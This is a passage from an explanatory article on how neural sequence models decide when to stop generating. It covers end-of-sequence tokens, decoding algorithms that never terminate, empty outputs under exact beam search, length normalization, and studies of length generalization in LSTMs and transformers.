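# How neural sequence models decide when to stop

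## What stopping means for a sequence model

A sequence model is a neural network that reads and writes sequences of symbols, most often text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are sequence models, and so are much smaller networks that researchers train to copy strings or add numbers. They all repeat the same calculation, and each round adds a little to the result. Nothing in the calculation marks the point where the work is complete, so every such system needs a stopping rule, which is any procedure, learned or hand-built, that determines when output or computation ends. Stopping too soon leaves the answer unfinished, while stopping too late wastes computation and sometimes spoils an answer that was already right.

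### How a sequence model writes

The basic unit of text for these models is the token, which may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single digit. A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens available to it. To continue a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This cycle is called next-token generation, and it repeats about once per token in the answer.

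The cycle is easiest to see in a recurrent neural network, an older and simpler design than the one in today's chatbots. As Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, describe it, the network takes in one token at each step, updates a list of numbers known as the hidden state, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, writes this as

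$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad z_t = W_y h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the token at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $F$ is the update that training has shaped, and the matrix $W_y$ turns the hidden state into a score for every token.

The hidden state is all that such a network carries forward from what it has read. Dräger gave networks eight symbols and an instruction to copy them two, three or four times and then end. The networks received no further input after the instruction, so whatever made them end after the sixteenth symbol rather than the twenty-fourth had to be in the hidden state already.

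Most current language models are transformers, which compute a list of numbers for every token at every layer rather than keeping a single running summary. Each layer can draw on the lists for earlier tokens. Researchers call these lists hidden states too.

Many models now write out their working before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace. It consists of ordinary tokens from the same cycle, and a special token, the closing tag, ends it and begins the answer. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) distinguishes these reasoning models from earlier ones that wrote out steps only when prompted. In its account, a reasoning model keeps its thinking tokens separate from its output tokens, and its developers train the reasoning itself with rewards. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) used "reasoning trace" in a stricter sense, to mean a set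 of given statements plus a chain of steps, each of which selected some statements and drew one inference from them. The term now covers any text before the answer, whether or not its steps follow from one another.

### The output, the reasoning and the internal steps

A model that reasons before it answers has to end its reasoning and then, separately, its answer. Some models also have to end a repeated computation within each generation step. In an ordinary transformer, the designer fixes the number of layers, so every token gets the same amount of computation. A looped model applies the same layers several times before it produces an output, and the number of repetitions can vary, so there must be a way to determine that number.

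Adding two binary numbers, which can be any length, shows how each of these can go wrong. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) use the example 1011 + 0110 (eleven plus six) in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*. The correct output is 10001 (seventeen), followed by a token that ends the output. They count an answer as correct only if the whole sequence is right, including the end token.

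If a model should output 10001, which is seventeen in binary, but stops one token early, it writes 1000. Every digit is correct, but the number is eight. If it stops one token late, with an extra 0, the number is thirty-four. In both cases, the model may have done the arithmetic perfectly.

Now suppose the model first works through the columns from right to left in a reasoning trace. If the trace ends after the fourth column, before the last carry, the model has written 0001 and will probably answer one. If the trace continues, the model might reach 10001, then recheck the columns, drop a carry and replace the right answer with a wrong one. It might also keep rechecking until it reaches a token limit and never write the answer.

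The internal steps need more explanation, because nobody sees them in the text. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, proved that a fixed operation, repeated $n+1$ times, adds two $n$-digit binary numbers. Each repetition compares the two rows of digits. Where exactly one row has a 1, a 1 goes into the partial sum (the operation XOR), and where both have a 1, a carry goes to the next column on the left (the operation AND). Leaving aside the shifts that put the digits in their output positions, the example runs like this:

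| Repetition | Partial sum | Carries | In decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01011 | 00110 | 11 + 6 |
| 1 | 01101 | 00100 | 13 + 4 |
| 2 | 01001 | 01000 | 9 + 8 |
| 3 | 00001 | 10000 | 1 + 16 |
| 4 | 10001 | 00000 | 17 + 0 |

The two rows always add up to 17, but the partial sum is the answer only when no carries remain. The partial sum goes from 13 to 9 to 1 to 17. A model that stops one repetition early gives 1, which is further from 17 than the 13 it would give by stopping three early, so the partial sum is a poor guide to how much work is left.

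In theory, stopping late does no harm here, because once the carries are gone, another repetition changes nothing. But a trained network only approximates the procedure and may not settle in the same way. Fan and colleagues found that their addition models held the right answer for a number of further steps, although the training did not require it. Kuo and colleagues trained looped models on addition with one prescribed number of loops for each input. These models were often accurate only over a narrow range of loop counts, with predictions that kept changing from one loop to the next. *PAR* (2026) reports a severe loss of accuracy on a different task, in which the model must track a state through a long series of changes. On inputs sixteen times the training length, models trained to answer at one fixed depth were right at the correct number of loops, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero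 within a few more.

These failures can occur separately. A looped model can run the right number of repetitions but put the end token in the wrong place. A reasoning model can end its trace at a sensible point but then ramble in the answer.

### Four common practices

Researchers and developers have mostly dealt with stopping in four ways. In experiments, they often score the output at the length of the correct answer. This is a length oracle, and a deployed model can't use it because nobody knows the answer in advance. A second method is to set a budget, a limit on tokens or steps that applies regardless of the model's state. A third is to train the model to emit an end-of-sequence token (EOS), a special vocabulary item that ends the output. The fourth is to write a signal by hand, such as a rule that halts the model once its confidence is high enough or its answer has stopped changing.

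Real systems combine these methods. A chatbot normally ends its reply with an end token, and a length limit stops it if it never produces one.

### Turing's halting problem

"Halting" already has an exact meaning in computer science, where a program halts if it finishes rather than running forever. In a paper submitted in 1936, Alan Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine whether a program will halt for every possible program and input. In the usual argument, if such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is a halt and halting if the prediction is an endless loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about all programs.

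The result applies to sequence models, at least idealised ones. Chen and colleagues asked whether a given recurrent network is certain to finish, meaning that the probabilities of its finite outputs add up to one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls this property tightness. Chen and colleagues built a network that simulates an arbitrary program. If the program halts, the network's end token eventually becomes far likelier than any other token, and the finite outputs account for all the probability. If the program never halts, the probability of the end token shrinks so fast that finite outputs account for less than 15% of the total, so the network most likely writes forever. A general test for tightness would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. The construction needs hidden states of unlimited precision, which no physical computer has.

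In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) wrote that a network would ideally use the smallest number of internal steps that solves the problem. Finding that number in the most general case, he argued, would amount to determining the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and hence to solving the halting problem. Graves gave no proof, and the argument is loose because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. He used it to justify a practical substitute, which was to add a penalty for computation time to the training objective and let the network trade accuracy against speed.

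Turing's theorem rules out a stopping rule that works perfectly for all tasks, but not one that works perfectly for addition, where the answer has at most $n+1$ digits and $n+1$ repetitions always suffice. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the failures in the addition example. In Dräger's copying task, the stopping point is eight times the requested number of copies. A few lines of ordinary code could compute the stopping point for either task, and most of the documented failures of learned stopping come from tasks like these. Any budget will make a model stop, but it is hard to make the model stop in the right place.

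Even where the general problem is undecidable, particular cases can be tractable, including programs that people actually write. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each would terminate. With ten predictions per program and only unanimous verdicts accepted, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have placed second and third among the specialised tools. The models were much weaker at proof, supplying a valid demonstration for only about 41% of the programs they correctly said could run forever. Predicting whether someone else's program will end is a different skill from ending one's own output at the right point, so this result is of little direct use for understanding stopping rules.

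Undecidability is more relevant in practice to open-ended search. A model looking for a proof of a conjecture can stop when it finds one, and software can check the proof. If it has found nothing after a week, no general method can determine whether it would find a proof by continuing. Any rule for when to give up will sometimes end the search too soon or prolong it for nothing.

### From single-step answers to inference-time scaling

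Creswell and Shanahan observed in 2022 that the problem of when to stop "rarely features in the deep learning literature" because models typically answered in a single step. They noted exceptions, including the end token in text generation and the work of Graves.

Their own system drew one inference at a time, and after each one a separately trained language model, the halter, checked whether the question could now be answered. If not, the system drew another inference, up to a set number of rounds, and then returned "Unknown". Given correct proofs to read, the halter produced the right answer almost every time on a set of logic puzzles and 88.8% of the time on school science questions. The "Unknown" option was also useful, because accuracy rose when the researchers excluded the questions with that result.

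Models no longer typically answer in a single step. Inference-time scaling means using more computation when a model runs, rather than when it is trained, to improve its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures this extra computation by the number of tokens a model generates or the number of reasoning paths it explores. Developers can lengthen one attempt or run many in parallel. Lengthening an attempt makes stopping a decision about both quality and cost, because each additional token costs money and may not improve the answer.

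Letting a model use more tokens before it stops often helps a great deal. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models released between April 2025 and April 2026 with token limits ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Scores on advanced mathematics, command-line work and expert-level questions kept rising well past the usual limits, though other benchmarks gained less. Such gains depend on more than length. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it yields varied, relevant attempts and something reliable can judge them. Without those conditions, more reasoning may only produce more errors.

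McFadyen and colleagues compared two conditions on five of the benchmarks. In the first, the software told the model whether each submitted answer was correct and ended the run at the first fully correct one. In the second, it only acknowledged each submission, and the run continued until the tokens ran out or a separate model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. The answer key, a token budget or a hand-built check ended the runs. In the second condition, a model that had solved the problem could end its run early only by repeatedly submitting the same answer.

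## Stopping by an end-of-sequence token

An end-of-sequence token lets a model end its own output without an answer key, a judge or a budget. Developers add this token to the vocabulary, put it at the end of every training text, and train the model to predict it like any other token.

With this method, some outputs never end, and others are empty because the end-of-sequence token comes first. Both failures depend on how the software picks tokens as well as on the probabilities the model has learned.

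### One vocabulary item among thousands

The usual training objective, maximum likelihood, raises the probability of whichever token actually comes next in the training text. For a text $y_1, \dots, y_T$ whose last token $y_T$ is the end token, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. Only the last term rewards the model for ending. The earlier terms push the end token down indirectly, because probabilities add up to one and raising the correct token lowers the rest. A text of 100 tokens therefore gives the model one example of stopping and 99 of carrying on, and nothing in the loss refers to length as such.

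Many speech synthesis systems produce sound as a series of frames, which are short slices of audio represented by continuous numbers. They have no vocabulary to hold an end token, so they need another way to stop. *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* (2024) describes a system with a small extra layer that predicts the probability of stopping at every frame and has its own term in the training loss. In *A Comparative Study on Transformer vs RNN in Speech Applications* (2019), generation ends once a stopping probability like this passes a threshold such as 0.5.

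A separate stop output makes the shortage of stopping examples easy to see and correct for. *Neural Speech Synthesis with Transformer Network* (2018) notes that each recording has one "stop" frame and hundreds of "continue" frames, an imbalance that can make the system keep talking indefinitely. Multiplying the loss on the stop frame by 5 to 8 solved the problem. In *GEPARD* (2026), a speech model for live dialogue, about one frame in 150 is a stop frame, and the loss on it is multiplied by 25.

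If the true chance of ending at some frame is $q$, training with weight $w$ pushes the output towards $wq/(wq + 1 - q)$. With a weight of 5, the output reaches 0.5 when the true chance is one in six. The system therefore stops more readily, but its output overestimates the chance of ending.

### From stopping probabilities to lengths

An end token and a separate stop output both supply a stopping probability, the chance of stopping at a step given that the model has not stopped before it. Let $h_t$ be this probability at step $t$ (the letter no longer stands for the hidden state). In a text model it depends on the words so far, and $h_t$ is then the average over all outputs still running at that step. An output has length $t$, counting the end token, if it continues through the first $t-1$ steps and stops at the next one:

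$$P(\text{length} = t) = h_t \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} (1 - h_s).$$

The likelihood that *GEPARD* assigns to a recording contains the logarithm of this expression. *GEPARD* leaves out the factor $h_t$ for truncated recordings, since truncation shows only that the speech had not ended yet.

Suppose the stopping probability is 0.01 at every step. The mean length is $1/0.01 = 100$, but half of the outputs end by step 69, about 5% run past step 300, and the most likely length is 1. A model can therefore have the right average length and still almost never end in the right place. To end reliably at step 100, it needs a stopping probability near zero for the first 99 steps and near one at step 100.

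Now suppose that $h_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, so that the stopping probability is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, and so on. It is never zero, so it may seem that every output must end eventually. But the chance of still running after $t$ steps is

$$\prod_{s=1}^{t} \left(1 - \frac{1}{(s+1)^2}\right) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{s(s+2)}{(s+1)^2} = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)},$$

because nearly all the factors cancel. This tends to 1/2 as $t$ grows, so half of the probability never stops. About 45% of outputs end within ten steps, and only another 5% or so ever will.

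In general, a model whose stopping probabilities are all below one is certain to stop if and only if they sum to infinity. The sum of $1/(t+1)^2$ is finite, so a model with those stopping probabilities may never stop. The sum of $1/(t+1)$ is infinite, so a model with those probabilities always stops, although its mean length is infinite. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* gives a related test for this certainty of stopping, known as tightness. The test requires a lower bound on the end token's probability that holds for every text and depends only on the length of the text so far.

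Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) describe how probability can "leak" onto infinite sequences and prove that many popular families of language model do not leak, in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*.

### Why a model that stops with probability one can run forever

*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as consistent if it gives infinite outputs a total probability of zero, a property also called tightness. The paper shows that a network is consistent if its hidden-state values stay within fixed bounds, as they do in most practical designs. The end token's score then cannot fall indefinitely, so its probability stays above some positive number $\xi$. The chance that the model is still generating after $t$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which tends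 to zero.

However, most software does not draw tokens with exactly the probabilities that the model gives them. A decoding algorithm is the procedure that turns those probabilities into a choice, and several common ones discard the less likely tokens:

- Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.
- Top-k sampling draws from the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold.

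Welleck and colleagues call a decoding algorithm consistent with respect to a consistent model if its outputs also have zero probability of being infinite. Greedy decoding, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling can all fail this test. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of 50 words plus an end token, and at every step give the end token a probability of 0.01 and each word 0.0198. If the software samples from the full vocabulary, the output ends after 100 steps on average. Greedy decoding never picks the end token because every word is more probable. Top-k sampling with $k = 50$ excludes the end token, as does nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only 46 words. With any of these three methods, the output never ends.

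Their proof uses a small recurrent network with the same feature, in which the end token always ranks last. To test whether trained models behave this way, they gave networks the first ten tokens of Wikipedia sentences and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Sampling from the full vocabulary produced none, but greedy decoding produced them for 12.35% of prompts with a simple recurrent network and 1.53% with an LSTM, a recurrent network with a better memory. With top-k and nucleus sampling, the rates were at most 0.13%. In GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, greedy decoding reached a shorter limit of 500 tokens on 37.91% of prompts. Some of the outputs that reached these limits repeat a phrase over and over, as reasoning models sometimes do.

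The remedy for sampling is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step, however low it ranks. This can't help greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-ranked token.

### Self-terminating models

Welleck and colleagues therefore changed the model itself. Let $a_t$ be the network's score for the end token at step $t$, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Their self-terminating model sets

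$$h_t = 1 - \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(a_s),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that the designer chooses. The other tokens share the remaining probability in the usual way. Each new factor is below $1-\varepsilon$, so the product keeps shrinking and the stopping probability can only rise. It is always at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Once it passes one half, the end token must rank first, and even greedy decoding has to pick it.

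This floor reaches one half after about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps, which is 693 steps for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 6,931 for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Consistent with this, no greedy output in the experiments reached the 1,500-token limit at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, but a few did at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

The self-terminating version of GPT-2 produced no outputs that reached the limit, but its perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

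A stopping probability that can only rise is a poor fit for language. *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a training set with two equally common sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The stopping probability should be one half after "boy". If the sentence continues, the probability should drop to almost zero until "girl". In a self-terminating model, the stopping probability can't drop once it reaches one half, so each of the five words after the comma can have a probability of at most one half.

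Their alternative keeps the rising floor but lets the stopping probability move freely above it. After simplification, their formula is

$$h_t = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t\,\bigl(1-\sigma(a_t)\bigr).$$

The formula uses only the current score $a_t$, so the stopping probability can fall from one step to the next. The lower bound on this probability still tends to one, so every output must eventually end under greedy decoding, beam search, top-k or nucleus sampling. In GPT-2, the stopping probability rose after full stops and fell again when the text continued.

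The table gives the results for greedy decoding. The two research groups used different limits, so their rates of endless output are not directly comparable.

| Model and study | End-token formula | Perplexity | Outputs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, limit 1,500 (Welleck and colleagues) | Ordinary | 178.19 | 1.48% |
| | Self-terminating, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | 186.04 | 0% |
| GPT-2, limit 500 (Welleck and colleagues) | Ordinary | 20.92 | 37.91% |
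| | Self-terminating, $\varepsilon = 0.0025$ | 27.25 | 0% |
| GPT-2, limit 1,000 (Choi and colleagues) | Ordinary | 20.72 | 27% |
| | Non-monotonic, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ | 20.69 | 23% |
| | Non-monotonic, $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ | 21.63 | 7% |

The non-monotonic version with the best perplexity is no worse than the ordinary model on that measure, but it does little to make outputs end. The drop from 27% to 23% is smaller than the variation between training runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the floor is only about 1% after 1,000 tokens and would need about 69,000 tokens to reach one half, whereas GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. The proof that every output ends is therefore of little use at this setting, because the end may come long after that limit. The larger $\varepsilon$ raises the floor to 39% after 1,000 tokens, which is enough to matter, but perplexity gets worse.

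In some cases, the decoding algorithm mattered more. When Choi and colleagues sampled from the two most probable tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, no output from ordinary GPT-2 reached the limit.

### Short and empty translations

Greedy decoding can run forever because it compares the end token with other single tokens. A search for the most probable complete output compares whole sequences, and it tends to return outputs that are too short. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.0001 at the first step. Greedy decoding will not pick it there. But the empty output has a total probability of 0.0001, and a good 20-word sentence may well have a lower one, because its probability is the product of 21 numbers below one (one for each word and one for the end token). Search would then rank the empty output above the sentence.

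This problem became apparent in machine translation because translation systems normally use beam search. At each step, beam search extends every partial translation it has kept by one token, then keeps a fixed number of the best results, called the beam size. A larger beam generally comes closer to finding the most probable translation.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that finds the most probable translation exactly. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. On 2,169 sentences translated from English into German, beam search with a beam size of 10 scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100, while exact search scored 2.1. Beam search produced good translations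 only because it usually missed the most probable one, which was empty for 51.8% of the sentences and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

Exact search also produced empty translations with other networks, 47.7% of the time for a recurrent model and 25.8% for a larger transformer. Approximate search can also produce outputs that are too short. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that translation quality peaked at a beam size of 10 and then fell as the outputs became too short.

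Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, give the arithmetic for German-to-English translation. Their model gave the words of a correct translation an average log-probability of −0.40, so a 20-word translation scored about −8.0 and beat the empty translation, which scored −8.94. When they added label smoothing, a common training technique that moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others, the average fell to −0.51 per word. The 20-word translation then scored −10.2 and lost to the empty one, which scored −9.41. Label smoothing is only part of the explanation, because even without it, the empty translation wins at −0.40 per word once the sentence reaches 23 words, and 43% of the outputs in their test were empty.

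### Why ending early scores so well

For a full sentence to beat a version cut off before position $t$, the end token's probability at that point must be lower than the probability of everything that should still follow:

$$p(\text{EOS} \mid y_{<t}) < \prod_{s=t}^{T} p(y_s \mid y_{<s}).$$

Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, argue that this requires the end token's probability to vary far more than any other token's. It must be tiny near the start of a long sentence and close to one at the end. Ordinary training treats the end token like any other. They checked the inequality at every position of the correct translations, and it failed at 34% to 56% of positions, depending on the system.

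Shi and colleagues identify a more specific cause, the use of one end token for sentences of every length. The network scores each token by comparing its current state with a fixed list of numbers for that token. Because the end token's list has to match the states at the end of short, medium and long sentences, it also partly matches states at positions where no training sentence ended. They had removed all empty translations from their English–German training data, so the end token should have been among the least likely first words. But its log-probability as the first word was −9.41, compared with −17.67 for the least likely word.

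They tested this by making sentence length more predictable. For each source length, they kept only the sentence pairs with the most common target lengths, enough to cover half of the pairs. On English to German without label smoothing, the share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 1%. When training sentences vary less in length, the model assigns less probability to stopping at positions where no sentence ends.

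Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, attributes empty translations partly to the training data. In a large collection of European Parliament proceedings, 0.39% of the German texts have an empty English translation. That is about one in 256, or $1/2^8$. If a good translation involves more than eight equally balanced choices between two wordings, there are more than 256 good translations, and each is less likely than the empty one. A model that reproduced the data perfectly would therefore also give the empty translation a higher probability than any good one. On this view, Stahlberg and Byrne were too quick to treat the empty translations as a failure of the model.

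But noise of this kind can't explain the outputs that Shi and colleagues reported, because their data contained no empty translations. Yoshida answers that the data also contain translations cut off after a word or two, from which a model could reasonably infer that a translation might stop anywhere. That is plausible, but model error seems to contribute too. When Yoshida trained GPT-2 on clean five-sentence stories, the most probable final sentence was empty for 29% of them, which he accepts as the model's own error.

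The problem persisted in larger models. Yoshida ran an exact search on three language models with seven billion parameters each, using 1,000 user instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, and for 16.0% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were. Chatbots seldom return empty responses because their software does not search for the most probable response.

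Apart from when to stop, what these models have learned is often sound. When Yoshida fixed the length in advance, the most probable translations were mostly grammatical. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the most probable output of any length was empty, while the most probable twelve-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

### Length normalization and other repairs

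The most common fix, length normalization, divides a translation's log-probability by its length, so the search compares averages instead of totals. In the example from Shi and colleagues, the 20-word translation then scores −0.40 per word and beats the empty one at −8.94. A related method adds a fixed bonus to the score for every word.

Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalization with exact search on the 48% of their sentences for which this slower search was practical. Normalization raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4 and brought the translations to about the right length. Ordinary beam search, with a beam size of 10 and no normalization, still scored slightly higher, at 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne also object that dividing by length has no basis in probability and often works only for the beam size it was tuned for. Requiring translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source didn't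 solve the problem either, because many came out only slightly longer than that.

Shi and colleagues instead gave each sentence length its own end token, 512 in all, and let an output end only with the token for its current length. In German-to-English translation with label smoothing, empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. This strongly supports their explanation, but the translations were still on average only 74% as long as the human ones, so a bias towards short outputs remained.

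Other fixes are applied during training. Kulikov and colleagues added a penalty at each position where cutting the sentence off was more probable than the full sentence. The share of such positions fell from 34% to 3% in one system and from 56% to 17% in another. Translations from large beams improved but were still no better than those from small beams, which did not improve. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) describes models that can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero. In these models, it was much rarer for the empty output to be more probable than the beam search result.

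### Image captions that end too early

A model can also stop too soon because its training texts were short. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) studied three models that describe images. All three contained language models that could write long texts, but further training on brief captions had left them producing about ten words per image.

In their method, the model writes a caption, and a small training step then lowers the probability of the end token where the caption ended. Repeating this over many images gradually lengthens the captions. The method needs no detailed captions and no judge of quality. The researchers trained only the part that connects the image system to the language model, and they used a very low learning rate because higher ones made the output degenerate.

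On a set of detailed descriptions, captions from one of the models, BLIP-2 with a T5 language model, grew from 10 to 39 words after training. A score for correct objects, attributes and relations rose from 34.6 to 46.5, and a coherence rating by GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 3.0 to 3.5. When the researchers instead blocked the end token in the original model, captions reached 31 words, but coherence dropped to 2.2. The text read like several short captions strung together, because the model kept writing after it had finished. Training, by contrast, had changed how the model composed the whole caption.

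The gains were uneven, and coherence fell from 3.1 to 2.4 in the version of BLIP-2 that uses a different language model, OPT. The researchers suspect this happened because that version's captioning training used a line break as the end token instead of the one OPT had originally learned.

Longer captions also contained more errors. The T5 version went from mentioning 44% of the objects in the reference captions to mentioning 61%, but the rate of objects absent from those captions rose from 2.4% to 7.3%. The second figure overstates the problem, because the reference captions are short and omit things that are in the picture. Even so, the researchers found that prolonged training led to more invented details and more repetition. The loss always favours a lower probability of ending, however long the caption already is. The researchers ended training when captions reached 60 tokens, the most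 that fitted in their graphics card's memory.

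## What learning to emit the end token does inside the network

In the captioning experiments, lowering the probability of the end token changed how a model composed whole captions. Researchers can study how that token affects the rest of a network by leaving it out of training. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained two matched sets of networks on the same sequences, but added an end token to each sequence for only one set. They then tested length generalization, which is performance on sequences longer than any in training. The networks trained with end tokens usually did worse, even when they no longer had to predict where to end.

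### Closing brackets at ten times the training length

The simplest task used strings of round and square brackets, such as ( [ ] ), in which every bracket must close in the right order. To predict a closing bracket, a network must track which brackets are still open. Newman and colleagues capped the number of brackets open at once at four, six or eight. They trained small LSTMs until the networks closed brackets perfectly in new strings of the same length as the training strings, then tested them on strings about ten times as long.

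Wherever a closing bracket could come next, the network passed if it gave the correct type more than 80% of the total probability it assigned to closing brackets. The pass rate was calculated separately for each distance between a bracket and its partner, then averaged across distances so that the many close pairs didn't dominate the score.

| Most brackets open at once | Training length | Test length | Score, trained with end token | Score, trained without |
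|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The correct closing bracket doesn't depend on the length of the string, so one extra token after 88 or more brackets should have made no difference.

The hidden states suggest why it did. Newman and colleagues plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. In networks trained with and without an end token, the states formed clusters that matched the brackets still open, and the network jumped from cluster to cluster as it read. But in the networks trained with an end token, the clusters were stretched out, with states from early in the string at one end and those from late in the string at the other. Newman and colleagues call these stretched clusters length manifolds. These manifolds probably form because the network has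 to track its position to predict the end token, since no training string ended before a certain length, even if all its brackets had closed earlier.

Past the training length, the states bunched up at the tips of the clusters or left them, and the jumps between clusters began to go wrong. A further experiment supports the idea that position tracking caused the errors, though the plots alone can't prove it. The networks trained without an end token still had a clue to length, because every training string finished with all its brackets closed, which made closing brackets more common near the end. When the researchers cut a random number of tokens off the end of each string, the score rose to 1.0 in all three conditions.

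A network trained without an end token can't end its own output, but its hidden states may still contain the information needed to do so. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state, to predict whether the string could end at each position. A string can end whenever no bracket is open. On the long strings, the probe was right 92%, 100% and 100% of the time for networks trained without an end token, compared with 90%, 95% and 97% for those trained with one.

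This is promising, but the probe needed labelled examples, and it only finds the places where a string is allowed to end. A long bracket string has many such places, but most tasks have fewer acceptable endpoints, and some have only one.

### Robot commands and length attractors

SCAN, a set of artificial commands for a robot, is a task of this stricter kind. The command "turn left thrice" requires exactly three left turns, and "walk around left thrice" requires 24 actions. In the standard test of length generalization, networks train on outputs of up to 22 actions and are tested on longer ones. About 80% of the test commands contain an "around ... thrice" pattern that is missing from the training set because it needs at least 24 actions. Newman and colleagues therefore also tried ten higher cutoffs, which let the networks see examples of the pattern during training.

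They counted an output as correct only if all of it matched exactly, and they used a length oracle to compare content alone. For networks trained with an end token, they blocked the token and made the network continue to the correct length. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Longest training output | With end token, own stopping | With end token, length oracle | Without end token, length oracle |
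|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| LSTM | 26 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 33 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Transformer | 22 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Transformer | 28 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Transformer | 36 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the standard cutoff, the LSTM trained without an end token did 43 points better than the one trained with it, the largest gap in the study. Letting the oracle choose the endpoint barely helped the LSTM trained with an end token, so that LSTM was getting the content wrong as well as the endpoint. At a cutoff of 36, the transformer typically got every long output right when the oracle chose the endpoint but none when it chose its own, so its only fault was in stopping. Training with the end token generally harmed the content less in transformers, and at one cutoff the transformers trained with it did slightly better than those trained without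 it.

The LSTM's hidden states moved freely between clusters until the end token became the most probable token. They then stayed in one cluster, even though Newman and colleagues had blocked the end token so that the network had to keep writing. The network then repeated its last action or produced irrelevant ones. The researchers call such a cluster a length attractor, and they found none in the networks trained without an end token. A length attractor plausibly forms because training never requires a network to produce anything after an end token.

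The hidden state did not always reach the attractor at the training limit. In one 48-action example, it got there only at position 33. Newman and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had some ability to continue past that limit, which the attractor suppressed.

The results were much weaker for translation from German to English. The researchers trained networks on sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Leaving out the end token changed the score on longer sentences by between −0.2 and +1.3 BLEU, with no consistent pattern. They had already removed final punctuation, but they suspect that ordinary sentences contain subtler clues to length, which the networks pick up with or without an end token. If so, removing the token from natural text doesn't remove the pressure to track position. The harm may instead be largely confined to simple artificial tasks,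 and this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Correct copies that end too soon

Zavoral, Variš and Bojar found a similar split between content and stopping in very small, one-layer transformers. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), they trained these networks to copy strings of the letters a and b, to flip them by swapping the two letters, or to reverse them. In the main experiments, the training strings were 31 to 40 letters long.

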